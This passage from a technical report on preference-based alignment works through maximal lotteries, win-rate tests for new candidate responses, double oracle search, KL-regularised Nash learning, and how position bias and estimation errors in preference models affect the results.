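With only a and b available, the best robust lottery chooses each with probability one half and guarantees a 25% win rate in either group. Option c loses to that lottery in both groups, winning 47.5% of comparisons. But always choosing c guarantees a 30% win rate, so once c is added, every robust lottery gives it positive probability.

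Developers can also ask people how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labellers reported that each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. On held-out data, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The amounts were hypothetical. The study also aimed to capture a single developer's preferences, so it leaves open how to weigh one person's strong preference against another's.

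A reward fitted to measured strengths can also be stable. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on people's utilities converges to each response's average utility. Adding a new response doesn't change the averages of the old ones, as long as people's utilities for the old ones stay the same. With enough data, developers could therefore add a response with lower average utility than the current favourite and refit the reward, and the favourite would still have the highest reward.

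## Testing new candidate responses against the current lottery

Suppose a developer has found a maximal lottery p over some responses to one prompt, and somebody then writes a new response z. By the basic stability result, p stays maximal if and only if z wins at most half of its comparisons with draws from p. The developer can estimate that win rate by sampling responses from p and comparing z with each.

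### The win-rate test

For each comparison, the developer shows a randomly chosen person two responses in random order, z and a draw from p, and records 1 if the person prefers z, 0 if they prefer the draw, and 1/2 if they are indifferent. The average estimates z's win rate against p. The developer can instead fix in advance how often each response from p appears. If p gives 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c, then 600 comparisons would compare z with a 360 times and with b and c 120 times each.

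A trained preference model can stand in for the people. The developer then needs one prediction per response in the support and takes the weighted average. (The next section deals with errors in those predictions.)

To test 1,000 newcomers, the developer needs 1,000 win rates, one for each newcomer against p. The newcomers don't need to be compared with each other, because p never draws them. If p draws from three responses, the test involves 3,000 pairs, while comparing every newcomer with every other would involve 499,500.

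The Best-of-Nash method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) samples N responses to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and answers with a draw from the resulting maximal lottery. The paper tests it with 64 samples per prompt, which means 2,016 pairs, and uses a language model to judge the answers against reference answers. The method raised the win rate from 63% to 74% on a summarisation dataset and from 24% to 49% on an instruction-following one.

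Hosseini and colleagues list the number of comparisons as a limitation of the method and suggest choosing pairs more selectively. The win-rate test is one way to do that. The developer could find the maximal lottery on three of the 64 responses and test the other 61 against it, which takes at most 186 pairs. If none of the 61 beats that lottery, it is also maximal on all 64.

### How many comparisons the test needs

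Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. If N such results are independent, the probability that their average falls at least t below the true mean is at most exp(−2Nt²).

If z's true win rate against p is at least 50%, the chance that it wins 45% or less of N comparisons is at most exp(−2N · 0.05²). This bound equals 5% when N is ln(20)/0.005, or about 600. So if the developer runs 600 comparisons and keeps p whenever z wins 45% or less of them, the chance of missing a response that beats p is at most about 5%.

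With 1,000 newcomers, a 5% risk for each could mean dozens of mistakes. To keep the risk of making any mistake below 5%, the developer can allow each newcomer a risk of 0.005%. This requires ln(20,000)/0.005, or about 2,000, comparisons per newcomer, for a total of about two million. The number per newcomer is only about three times as large as before, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of newcomers.

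Most newcomers won't need that many, since clear losers show up quickly:

| Observed win rate | Comparisons for a single newcomer | Comparisons for each of 1,000 newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| 45% | 600 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 150 | 500 |
| 30% | 38 | 124 |

The 45% cut-off applies to the observed win rate, so a newcomer with a true win rate of exactly 45% will score above it about half the time, and 600 comparisons will then be inconclusive. To clear such a newcomer with 95% probability as well, the developer can raise the cut-off to 47.5% and collect about 2,400 comparisons.

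Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The usual normal approximation for a count of wins requires about 270 comparisons instead of 600, and about 1,080 instead of 2,400.

Both calculations assume independent results. If the same ten people make all 600 judgements, the overall result mostly describes those ten people. To learn about a population, the developer needs to either pick a new person at random for each comparison or treat each person's average as a single result.

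### When the result is too close to call

If z wins between 45% and 55% of 600 comparisons, the developer can't tell at this error level whether it beats p. More comparisons can detect a win rate closer to 50%, but halving the distance from 50% takes four times as many. Option e from the five-voter example wins 52% of its comparisons with the old lottery, and it would take about 3,700 comparisons to show that this is more than half.

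A developer who collects more comparisons in batches, checks the results after every batch, and stops as soon as they fall below the cut-off has more than a 5% chance of a mistake, because each check is another opportunity for a lucky result. One remedy is to fix the number of checks beforehand and divide the 5% risk among them. With five checks at 1% each, a five-point gap requires about 920 comparisons.

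When it is unclear whether z beats p, it is safer to add z to the menu, measure it against each response already there and recompute the lottery. If z loses to p, an accurate recalculation gives it no probability and the developer has only done extra work, whereas wrongly keeping p leaves the prompt with a lottery that a known response beats.

Alternatively, the developer can settle for an approximate answer. Dudík and colleagues define an ε-approximate maximal lottery as one against which no option wins more than 1/2 + ε/2 of its comparisons. If the data rule out a win rate above 52% for z, then p meets this definition with ε = 0.04, provided no old option wins more than 52% against p either. Adding newcomers doesn't increase ε, because the definition limits each option's win rate separately. Even after a thousand newcomers, p still meets it with ε = 0.04 if each has a win rate of at most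 52%.

This approximation concerns win rates, not the probability of choosing each response. If a is the only response on the menu and z beats it by 51% to 49%, always choosing a is a good approximation, even though the exact maximal lottery over both responses always chooses z.

Many close results will come from rewordings of responses already in the support of p. Every response in the support wins exactly half of its comparisons with p, so a copy of one does too, and no amount of data will show otherwise. The developer can treat the copy and the original as one response.

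### Why rejected responses need another test

As option b showed in the original five-voter example, a response that loses to one lottery can get probability in the next. A developer who tests only the newest response can miss this. Take three voters, and let a, d and e be different responses from the earlier ones:

- a, d, e;
- d, e, a;
- e, a, d.

At first, only response a is available. Response d loses to it by 2–1, so the developer rejects d. Then e arrives and beats a by 2–1. If the developer now considers only a and e, the new lottery selects e with certainty. But d beats e by 2–1, so this lottery isn't maximal on the three responses. The developer would discover this only by testing d again. The maximal lottery gives a, d and e a probability of one third each.

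When the lottery changes, the developer therefore has to retest every rejected response, though rarely from scratch. If the developer has recorded results separately for each pair, they can average the old results again using the new probabilities. They only need new comparisons between the rejected responses and any responses that have just entered the support.

Some rejected responses can be ruled out again without new data. Moving a share s of the probability from some responses to others changes any win rate against the lottery by at most s. In the five-voter example, adding e moved 20% of the probability from b to e, so a response that had won less than 30% of its comparisons with the old lottery could not win more than half against the new one. In the three-voter example, all the probability moved from a to e, so d's earlier defeat did not show whether d would lose to the new lottery.

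The developer can permanently drop a response if everyone prefers another one that stays on the menu.

Some learning algorithms delete options permanently, but they use a stricter standard than one lost comparison with the current lottery. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes Sparse Sparring, which Balsubramani and colleagues proposed in 2016. This algorithm drops an action when confidence bounds show that the action can't be in the support of the maximal lottery over the full menu. Its guarantee assumes that this lottery is unique and puts positive probability on only a few actions.

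### The double oracle method

So far, this report has taken new responses as given. A developer can also search for responses that beat the lottery, using a standard method for games with too many options to list. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) developed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors. They called it the double oracle method because each side has an "oracle", a procedure that finds the best reply to any mixture of the other side's options.

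In the voting game both players choose from the same responses, so one menu and one oracle are enough:

1. Start with a small menu B, perhaps just one response.
2. Measure the margins between the responses in B and compute a maximal lottery p on B.
3. Search all possible responses for the one with the highest win rate against p.
4. If it wins more than half of its comparisons, add it to B and return to step 2.
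5. Otherwise, stop.

The stability result justifies the stopping rule. When the method stops, p is maximal on B and no response outside B beats it, so p is maximal among all responses. If there are finitely many responses, the method has to stop, because no response in B beats p and so every round adds a response that was not already in B.

Step 3 searches all the responses again in each round, so rejected responses are tested again. Starting from a in the three-voter example, the search finds e, which beats a. The lottery on a and e always selects e, and the next search finds d. The lottery on all three gives each a probability of one third, and the search then finds no response that beats it. The margin by which the lottery loses to its best challenger may not shrink in every round. In this example, the first and second lotteries both lost by 2–1.

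The developer can also stop early and still know how close the current lottery is to maximal. If the best reply to p wins 52% of its comparisons, p is approximately maximal with ε = 0.04. McMahan and colleagues use a stopping rule of this kind, based on upper and lower bounds on the game's value.

Their tests took between 14 and 47 rounds. On the largest problem they also solved directly as a single linear program, the double oracle method took 18 seconds and the linear program took 8,713 seconds.

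The search can be much slower in the worst case. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) show this in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* with a game in which two players each name a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The top number beats all the others, so it is the solution. But the best reply to any lower number is the next one up, so a search that starts at 0 has to go through every number. They then encode the numbers as strings of k binary choices, which gives a game that has a short description but takes about 2^k rounds to solve. They add that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough, even in games far too large to enumerate.

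The climb is slow because step 3 requires the best reply. The stopping argument still holds if step 3 accepts any response that beats p. In the number game with n = 1,000, picking a random winning number each time would reach the top in seven or eight additions on average, compared with 999 with best replies.

### Searching with language models

Step 3 is the hard one for language models because nobody can compare the lottery with every possible text. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which applies a method from this family, notes that exact best replies are rarely feasible. Such methods instead use a strong reply found by approximate search.

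In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the searcher. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and a description of the current mixture of strategies, and asked it to write a program that would beat the mixture. In one version, they returned losing programs to the model with their scores, for up to ten revisions.

The experiments used poker and rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. After 20 rounds, the version with an evolutionary search produced a rock-paper-scissors mixture that lost by about 25 points per match to the most damaging of 43 hand-written opponents. The corresponding loss with a conventional reinforcement learning oracle was 423 points.

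In principle, the same loop could ask a model to write a response that people would prefer to responses drawn from the current lottery. But each new response would need its own sample of human judgements or a preference model's predictions, whereas a program can compute the score in rock-paper-scissors exactly.

Other versions of the method adjust the probabilities a little after each round of play instead of solving the small menu exactly, so they need a rule for how much probability a new option gets at the start. Online Double Oracle, an earlier method, resets every option to an equal share whenever one is added. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new option the weight it would have earned if it had been available from the beginning, calculated from its average result against the opponent's past play. If two old options have weights 2 and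 1 and the new one earns 3, a reset would give each option a probability of 1/3, while this rule gives them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, which keeps the 2:1 ratio between the old options.

The difference matters to a developer who adds doubtful candidates as a precaution, because a reset gives even a clearly losing response the same probability as every other response until further updates lower it again.

### What a failed search leaves open

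The stopping rule requires that no response beats the lottery p, but failing to find one in a search does not prove that none exists. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 responses from a language model, tests each without error, and finds none that beats p. If at least 0.3% of the model's responses beat p, the chance of missing them all would be less than 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% do. With 64 samples, this upper bound rises to about 4.6%.

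This provides little evidence about responses the model almost never writes. A better answer might come from another model, or from a person who knows the subject. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which chooses only among responses the model produces and so can't recover good ones that the model gives negligible probability.

Further training doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They study a method that repeatedly samples responses from the current model, collects preferences and updates the model. In one case they construct, the method stays a fixed distance from the solution for a number of samples that grows exponentially as the penalty for leaving the starting model shrinks. With a penalty weight of 0.01, their bound gives a 95% probability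 that the method still hasn't succeeded after about 900 million samples.

That is a worst case built to defeat the method. To address it, they train a second policy that looks for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game, and sample from it as well. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version did better than the other training methods they tried.

### How long a settled answer lasts

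Suppose responses arrive in random order and the maximal lottery is unique at every stage. How likely is the maximal lottery on the first n responses to remain maximal once N responses have arrived?

Let k be the number of responses in the support of the lottery on all N. If all k were among the first n, the group already had this lottery then and has kept it since, because deleting unused options leaves a lottery maximal. If any of the k arrived later, the lottery must have changed. The probability that the lottery has not changed since the first n responses is therefore the chance that k particular responses all fall among the first n, about (n/N)^k.

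When the pool doubles, a lottery on a single response has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving. The chance is 1 in 8 for a lottery on three responses and 1 in 32 for a lottery on five.

Dudík and colleagues provide some evidence about which of these cases is typical. They computed maximal lotteries for more than a million menus drawn from 136 methods of ranking search results, using clicks from simulated users. The vast majority of the lotteries used one or three options, and none used more than five. Results may differ for language model responses. Random order is also a strong assumption, because newer responses often come from better models. A settled answer would then not last as long.

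A Condorcet winner has the best chance of lasting, but becomes rarer as the menu grows. Liu and colleagues calculate how fast. With a fixed number m of labellers, at least three, and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up, and "roughly" means up to logarithmic factors. With three labellers, this is one over the square root of n. With five it is n^(−2/3), and with any even number it is 1/n, because a tie is not enough to win.

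The rate alone doesn't give the probability for a particular menu. Even in the simplest case, with three labellers and no response more popular than another, Liu and colleagues' upper bound drops below 100% only for menus of more than 10^30 responses. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) gives a much sharper result for an odd number of labellers whose rankings are completely random. With three labellers, the probability is about 2.78/√n, or 9% for 1,000 responses and 3% for 10,000.

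Sauermann's formula also gives the chance that a Condorcet winner remains one as responses are added, assuming random rankings. By symmetry, each of n responses has the same chance of beating all the others, which is about 2.78/n^(3/2) for three labellers. The chance that a Condorcet winner on a menu of n is still the winner after the menu grows to N is therefore about (n/N)^(3/2), or 35% if the menu doubles and 3% if it grows tenfold.

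These results depend on how people form their rankings. Liu and colleagues assume that each labeller strictly ranks all the responses, independently of the other labellers. Each response has the same weight for every labeller. A labeller's first choice is drawn at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, the second is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If all the responses have equal weights, every ranking is equally likely.

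The theorem allows unequal weights, but the ratio between the largest and the smallest must stay within a fixed limit as the menu grows. The result depends heavily on this limit. If one response has ten times the weight of each of 999 others, a labeller prefers it to any particular rival with probability 10/11, but ranks it first only about 1% of the time. If its weight is instead ten times that of all its rivals combined, however many there are, each labeller ranks it first with probability 10/11, and with three labellers it is a Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time. A question with one clearly correct answer may be closer to this second case, and a request for a poem closer to the first.

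Sauermann makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. Some rentals are better than others, so a Condorcet winner should be more common than random rankings suggest. It can also be less common, for example when the options have a fixed circular order and each of three voters ranks them around the circle from a random starting point. The probability of a Condorcet winner is then about 3/n for n options, or 0.3% for 1,000. Sauermann proves that this is the lowest possible probability when the three rankings are drawn independently from a common distribution.

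## What changes with regularised training and estimated preferences

The test for new responses assumes that the developer has an exact maximal lottery and can measure win rates against it. Most training adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which leaves even clearly losing responses with some probability. Developers also rely on preference models, whose estimates contain errors and may depend on which response comes first.

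### The regularised game

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives two reasons for the penalty: a preference model is accurate only for responses similar to its training data, and the people who label the data make mistakes. Munos and colleagues add that a developer may want to keep the trained policy close to one already known to be safe.

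The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy π is from the reference policy μ:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/μ(y)), summing over all responses y.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favours responses that μ rarely produces. If μ gives each of two responses probability one half, a policy that always chooses one of them has a divergence from μ of log 2, or about 0.69.

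Write W(π, π′) for the win rate of policy π against policy π′. In the regularised game, the first player's payoff is

W(π, π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ).

Each player loses τ times their own policy's divergence from the reference policy, and the other player gains that amount, so a larger τ increases the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that for every positive τ the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, π_τ. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an economics concept in which players choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones.

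To find a formula for the equilibrium policy π, suppose a player moves a little probability from response x to response y. The payoff rises if W(y, π) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) is larger than the same expression for x. At the equilibrium no such move helps, so the expression has the same value for every response. Its average over draws from π is 1/2 − τ · KL(π, μ), because a policy wins half its comparisons with itself. Setting the two equal gives

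π(y) = μ(y) · exp((W(y, π) − 1/2)/τ + KL(π, μ)).

More simply, π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(W(y, π)/τ). The exponential is never zero, so π gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference policy μ can produce, and excludes any other response even if it beats everything else.

### How much probability a losing response keeps

Suppose the menu contains only a, and a developer adds z, which wins 40% of its comparisons with a. The maximal lottery still always chooses a. Now let the reference policy give a and z equal probability. Whatever policy π they face, z's win rate is ten points lower than a's, so the formula gives

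π(z)/π(a) = exp(−0.1/τ).

z gets 27% of the probability when τ is 0.1 and about 0.005% when τ is 0.01. The table also shows closer contests, and its last column uses the value that Munos and colleagues chose for their experiments.

| z's win rate against a | Share of z, τ = 0.1 | Share of z, τ = 0.01 | Share of z, τ = 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 27% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| 49% | 47.5% | 27% | 22% |
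| 49.9% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 46.9% |

A losing response can also change the relative probabilities of the others, as green does when it joins blue and red in the colour example. With τ at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the solution without green gives 73% to blue and 27% to red. Adding green changes this to about 64% for blue, 31% for red and 5% for green. Red gains relative to blue because it does better than blue against green. If τ is above about 0.43, green's share exceeds 20%, the level above which red is more probable than blue.

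For long texts, even a small τ can give the reference policy a lot of influence. Suppose a and z are both 100 words long, and the reference policy makes each word of z twice as likely as the corresponding word of a. Then z is 2^100 times as likely as a under the reference policy. With τ at 0.008, z would still be about 900 times as likely as a in the solution, even if everyone preferred a. The effect on whole answers is usually less extreme, because an answer can be phrased in many ways and the effect depends on the total reference probability of those phrasings.

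The penalty can also make reward training and Nash learning give different results even when a Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. If a strong penalty keeps the first two responses in a ratio of 2:1, a mixture of those two has an average reward of about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the third response, so reward training ranks the mixture higher. Nash learning ranks the third response higher because it wins 50.5% of its comparisons with the mixture.

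### Testing newcomers against a regularised policy

A regularised solution can lose to responses already on the menu. When τ is 0.1 in the example with a and z, response a wins 52.7% of its comparisons with the trained policy, because the policy sometimes chooses z. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) criticises regularised methods because their solutions don't guarantee a win rate of at least 50% against every opponent.

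The formula limits how badly a regularised policy can lose. Since π(y) is at most one and the divergence is never negative,

W(y, π) ≤ 1/2 + τ · log(1/μ(y)).

If the reference policy spreads its probability equally over 1,000 responses and τ is 0.008, no response wins more than about 55.5% of its comparisons with the solution. For a long response with a tiny reference probability, this limit can exceed 100%, which makes it uninformative.

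A developer who tests newcomers against the trained policy can therefore misjudge whether they beat the maximal lottery. Suppose a newcomer wins 49% of its comparisons with a and 75% with z. It loses to the maximal lottery, which always chooses a. But with τ at 0.1, it wins 56% of its comparisons with the trained policy, mostly because the policy sometimes chooses z. To avoid this, the developer can measure win rates against individual responses and compute the maximal lottery from those.

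### What happens as the penalty shrinks

As τ falls to zero, π_τ approaches a maximal lottery. If there are several, it approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof below assumes a finite menu on which μ gives every response positive probability.

Let p be any maximal lottery. At the equilibrium, a player can't get more than 1/2 by switching from π_τ to p, so

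W(p, π_τ) − τ · KL(p, μ) + τ · KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ 1/2.

Since p is maximal, W(p, π_τ) is at least 1/2. It follows that

KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(p, μ) for every maximal lottery p.

As τ falls to zero, the upper bound on W(y, π) falls to 1/2 for every response y, so no response beats any lottery that π_τ approaches. Such a lottery is therefore maximal, and by the inequality no other maximal lottery is closer to μ. Only one maximal lottery can be closest, because if two were tied, their half-and-half mixture would also be maximal and would be closer still, since KL divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. So π_τ can approach only this lottery.

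If the maximal lottery is unique, the reference policy does not affect the limit. If a newcomer strictly loses to that lottery, its share shrinks exponentially as 1/τ grows.

If a and z tie, with people split 5–5, both responses always have a win rate of 1/2, so the solution equals the reference policy for every τ. For example, if the reference policy chooses a 90% of the time, so does the trained policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the maximal lottery closest to it is the one with the highest entropy, which is also the lottery chosen by one of the selection rules discussed earlier.

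A newcomer that ties with a unique maximal lottery always gets some probability in the limit. After the tie, another maximal lottery gives the newcomer positive probability, and mixing in a little of that lottery reduces the divergence from μ. This is because the slope of x log x goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so giving a small enough probability to an unused response always lowers the divergence. Regularised training therefore changes the lottery after a tie, even though the old one is still maximal.

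### Methods that aim at the maximal lottery itself

A developer could try to reach the maximal lottery by using a very small τ, but training then takes longer. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. They prove that after T steps the divergence of π_τ from the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so halving τ roughly quadruples the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. With τ at 0.008 and 10,000 steps, as in their experiments, the bound is about 12.5, which guarantees little. The theorem also doesn't cover the simplified version for neural networks that they used in those experiments.

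Without any penalty, the average of all the policies during ordinary self-play approaches a maximal lottery, but the current policy can keep circling it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that using the average would require storing and running many copies of a language model.

One fix is to keep the penalty but update the reference policy. COMAL solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. In the example with a and z, each round with τ at 0.1 multiplies the ratio of z to a by exp(−1). The share of z falls from 50% to 27%, then 12%, then 5%, and reaches about 0.005% after ten rounds. A single round with τ at 0.01 gives the same share as those ten rounds.

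Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a maximal lottery if some maximal lottery gives positive probability to every response that the starting model can produce. A strictly losing newcomer violates this assumption, because no maximal lottery gives it positive probability. The method still works in the two-response example, but the theorem doesn't cover that example. Wang and colleagues prove convergence for a similar method that only needs the starting policy to give every response positive probability. They describe the solution as unique, which isn't always true when there are ties.

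Both papers include tests on language models. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, for up to 42 rounds, and their method won more than half of its comparisons with each competing method tested. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers. After three rounds, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in 79.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and lost in 9.6%. Keeping the reference policy fixed gave significantly worse results.

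These results show that moving the reference policy can improve a model, but they don't show that the model reached a maximal lottery. That would require evidence that no response beats it, which comparisons with a few opponents can't provide.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study a method with no penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Each round starts with a trial update based on the previous round's win rates. The method then measures how each response does against the trial policy and uses those results to make the real update. This prevents the policy from circling. They prove that after an initial period the policy's distance from a maximal lottery shrinks exponentially, and that the policy approaches the maximal lottery closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. As τ falls to zero, regularised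 training approaches the same lottery.

Their theorem also assumes that some maximal lottery gives every option some probability. Language models can produce countless responses that nobody would choose, so this assumption is unlikely to hold for them. In simulated games with 10 options, the method converged at the predicted exponential rate in every case, possibly including some that violated the assumption. It also did better than the alternatives in games with 100 options and a neural network. Methods with a fixed penalty stopped improving at a distance from the solution that depended on the size of the penalty. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method on a language model.

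Other recent work keeps the regularised solution as its target. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reaches it at an exponential rate without solving a separate optimisation problem at each step. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses two penalties, one for leaving the reference policy and one for leaving a recent version of the trained policy. The second makes training more stable, while the first still determines the solution. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a similar pair of penalties to image generators. With any of these methods, a new option that loses to the current lottery keeps some probability even if training fully succeeds.

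### When the order of the responses matters

The results so far assume that the win rate of x over y and the win rate of y over x sum to one. This is true by definition for votes, but a preference model may favour a response because of its position. Munos and colleagues built theirs from a language model that reads "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" and outputs a single number. They assume that the two orders agree, but this design does not guarantee it. Their published comparison of 14 trained models doesn't show whether the orders agree, because it gives each pair two win rates that sum to one.

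Suppose a preference model predicts that z beats a 40% of the time when z comes first, and that a beats z 48% of the time when a comes first. If a developer uses these predictions as payoffs and counts identical responses as ties, the first player's win rates are:

| First player's response | Opponent chooses a | Opponent chooses z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 48% |
| z | 40% | 50% |

If the first player chooses z with probability q, the win rate is 50 − 10q percent against a and 48 + 2q percent against z. The optimal policy maximises the lower of these two rates, which happens when they are equal, at q = 1/6. Yet a beats z in 54% of comparisons when the developer averages the two orders, because a wins 48% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second.

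In this example, the model lowers the score of whichever response comes first by six points. The first player can avoid that loss only by choosing the same response as the opponent, which makes it worthwhile to choose z sometimes. If the developer also applied the six-point loss to identical responses, the first would score 44% instead of 50%. Response a would then do better than z against both of the opponent's choices, and the first player would always choose a. A position bias of the same size for every pair, including identical responses, lowers every payoff equally, so it doesn't change the optimal policy.

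Shi and colleagues suggest fixing the score for identical responses at 50%. Their condition for selecting a Condorcet winner, described earlier, then holds if the model gets every majority right in both orders. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the model predicts that a loses to z when a comes first.

Self-play can also go wrong if the developer always puts the response being scored first and its opponent second. With the payoffs in the table, z then scores higher than a only when z makes up more than 5/6 of the policy. A model that starts by choosing z 90% of the time would therefore move towards always choosing z, even though a wins on average.

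Averaging the two orders solves both problems, because the averaged win rates for a pair always sum to one. This takes two predictions per pair, but during training the developer can get the same result on average from one prediction by choosing the order at random each time. If the bias shifts the log-odds of every comparison by the same amount, averaging gives the correct majority, although its size may be slightly wrong. If the bias varies with the content of the responses, averaging still makes the game symmetric but may favour the wrong response.

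### How errors in the win rates affect the test

Even a symmetric preference model gives only estimates. Suppose every estimated margin, as a share of voters, is within ε of the true one. The expected margin of a lottery p over a new option z is an average of these margins, so its error is also at most ε. The estimates can therefore be wrong about whether z beats p only if the true expected margin is within ε of zero.

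For example, if every predicted win rate is accurate to within two points, the verdict can be wrong only if z truly wins between 48% and 52% of its comparisons with p. In the five-voter example, that accuracy would be enough to reject option d, which wins 36%, but not to be sure about option e, which wins 52%.

If the developer also computed p from the estimates, p may not be exactly maximal, but no option can beat it by much. No option beats p in the estimates, so the true expected margin of p over any option is at least −ε. If the estimated win rates are off by at most two points, no option on the menu has a true win rate above 52% against p.

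The probabilities themselves can be much less accurate. If a beats b by 50.1% to 49.9%, the maximal lottery always chooses a. An error of 0.2 points would make it always choose b, though few people would mind, since they are almost evenly split. Cycles with small margins are also sensitive to small errors. If three options form a cycle and each win is by 51% to 49%, each option gets one third of the probability. If the preference model estimates one of the wins at 52%, the option outside that pair gets one half and the other two get a quarter each.

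Regularisation reduces this sensitivity. With equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.01, the error in the first example changes a's share from 52.5% to 47.5%, instead of from 100% to 0%. In general, if every win rate is wrong by at most δ, at most δ/(2τ) of the total probability shifts.

To prove this, let π be the regularised solution for the true win rates W and π′ the solution for the estimated win rates W′. Taking logarithms of the two solution formulas and subtracting gives

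τ · log(π(y)/π′(y)) = W(y, π) − W′(y, π′) + a constant.

Multiplying both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and summing over all responses makes the left side τ times the sum of KL(π, π′) and KL(π′, π). Let D be the sum of |π(y) − π′(y)| over all responses. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that the left side is at least τD². On the right side, the constant drops out because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Mirror symmetry cancels the remaining terms except those from the estimation errors, which contribute at most δD. So D is at most δ/τ, and the amount of probability that moves is half of D.

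The developer therefore faces a trade-off. With τ at 0.1, errors of one percentage point in the win rates can move at most 5% of the probability, but a newcomer that wins only 40% of the time against option a still gets 27% of the probability. With τ at 0.01, that newcomer gets almost none, but the same errors could move up to half of the probability.

It is hard to know how large the errors are. On the test summaries with the most reliable human ratings, the preference model of Munos and colleagues agreed with the raters about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. These figures don't show how accurate the predicted win rates are. If people split 60–40 on every pair, even a perfect model would agree with them only 60% of the time. A model can also predict every majority correctly and still get the margins wrong.

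The preference model's errors are likely to be larger for newcomers, which may differ from anything in its training data. Retraining the model on comparisons with the newcomer can help, but it may also change the predictions for the old pairs. Munos and colleagues argue that an ideal preference model wouldn't have this problem, since people's preferences between two responses don't depend on which other responses are in the data. They acknowledge that the predictions of a model trained on limited data can still depend on which responses the data includes. If the predicted margins between old responses change, the old lottery may no longer be maximal according to the model, even if the newcomer loses to it.

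Testing many newcomers makes mistakes more likely, as it does with small samples of human judgements. The developer can catch some of these mistakes by asking people to compare the apparent winners with p before changing the lottery.

A model can also learn to exploit such errors during training. Munos and colleagues suggest that this happened to a model they trained only to beat the starting model. With PaLM 2, a larger language model, as the judge, it beat the starting model 94% of the time, while the best Nash-MD models did so 98–99% of the time. But it also scored lower than those models according to the preference model used in training, with the penalty included. If it had successfully exploited the preference model, it should have scored higher than they did, so incomplete training is a more likely explanation.
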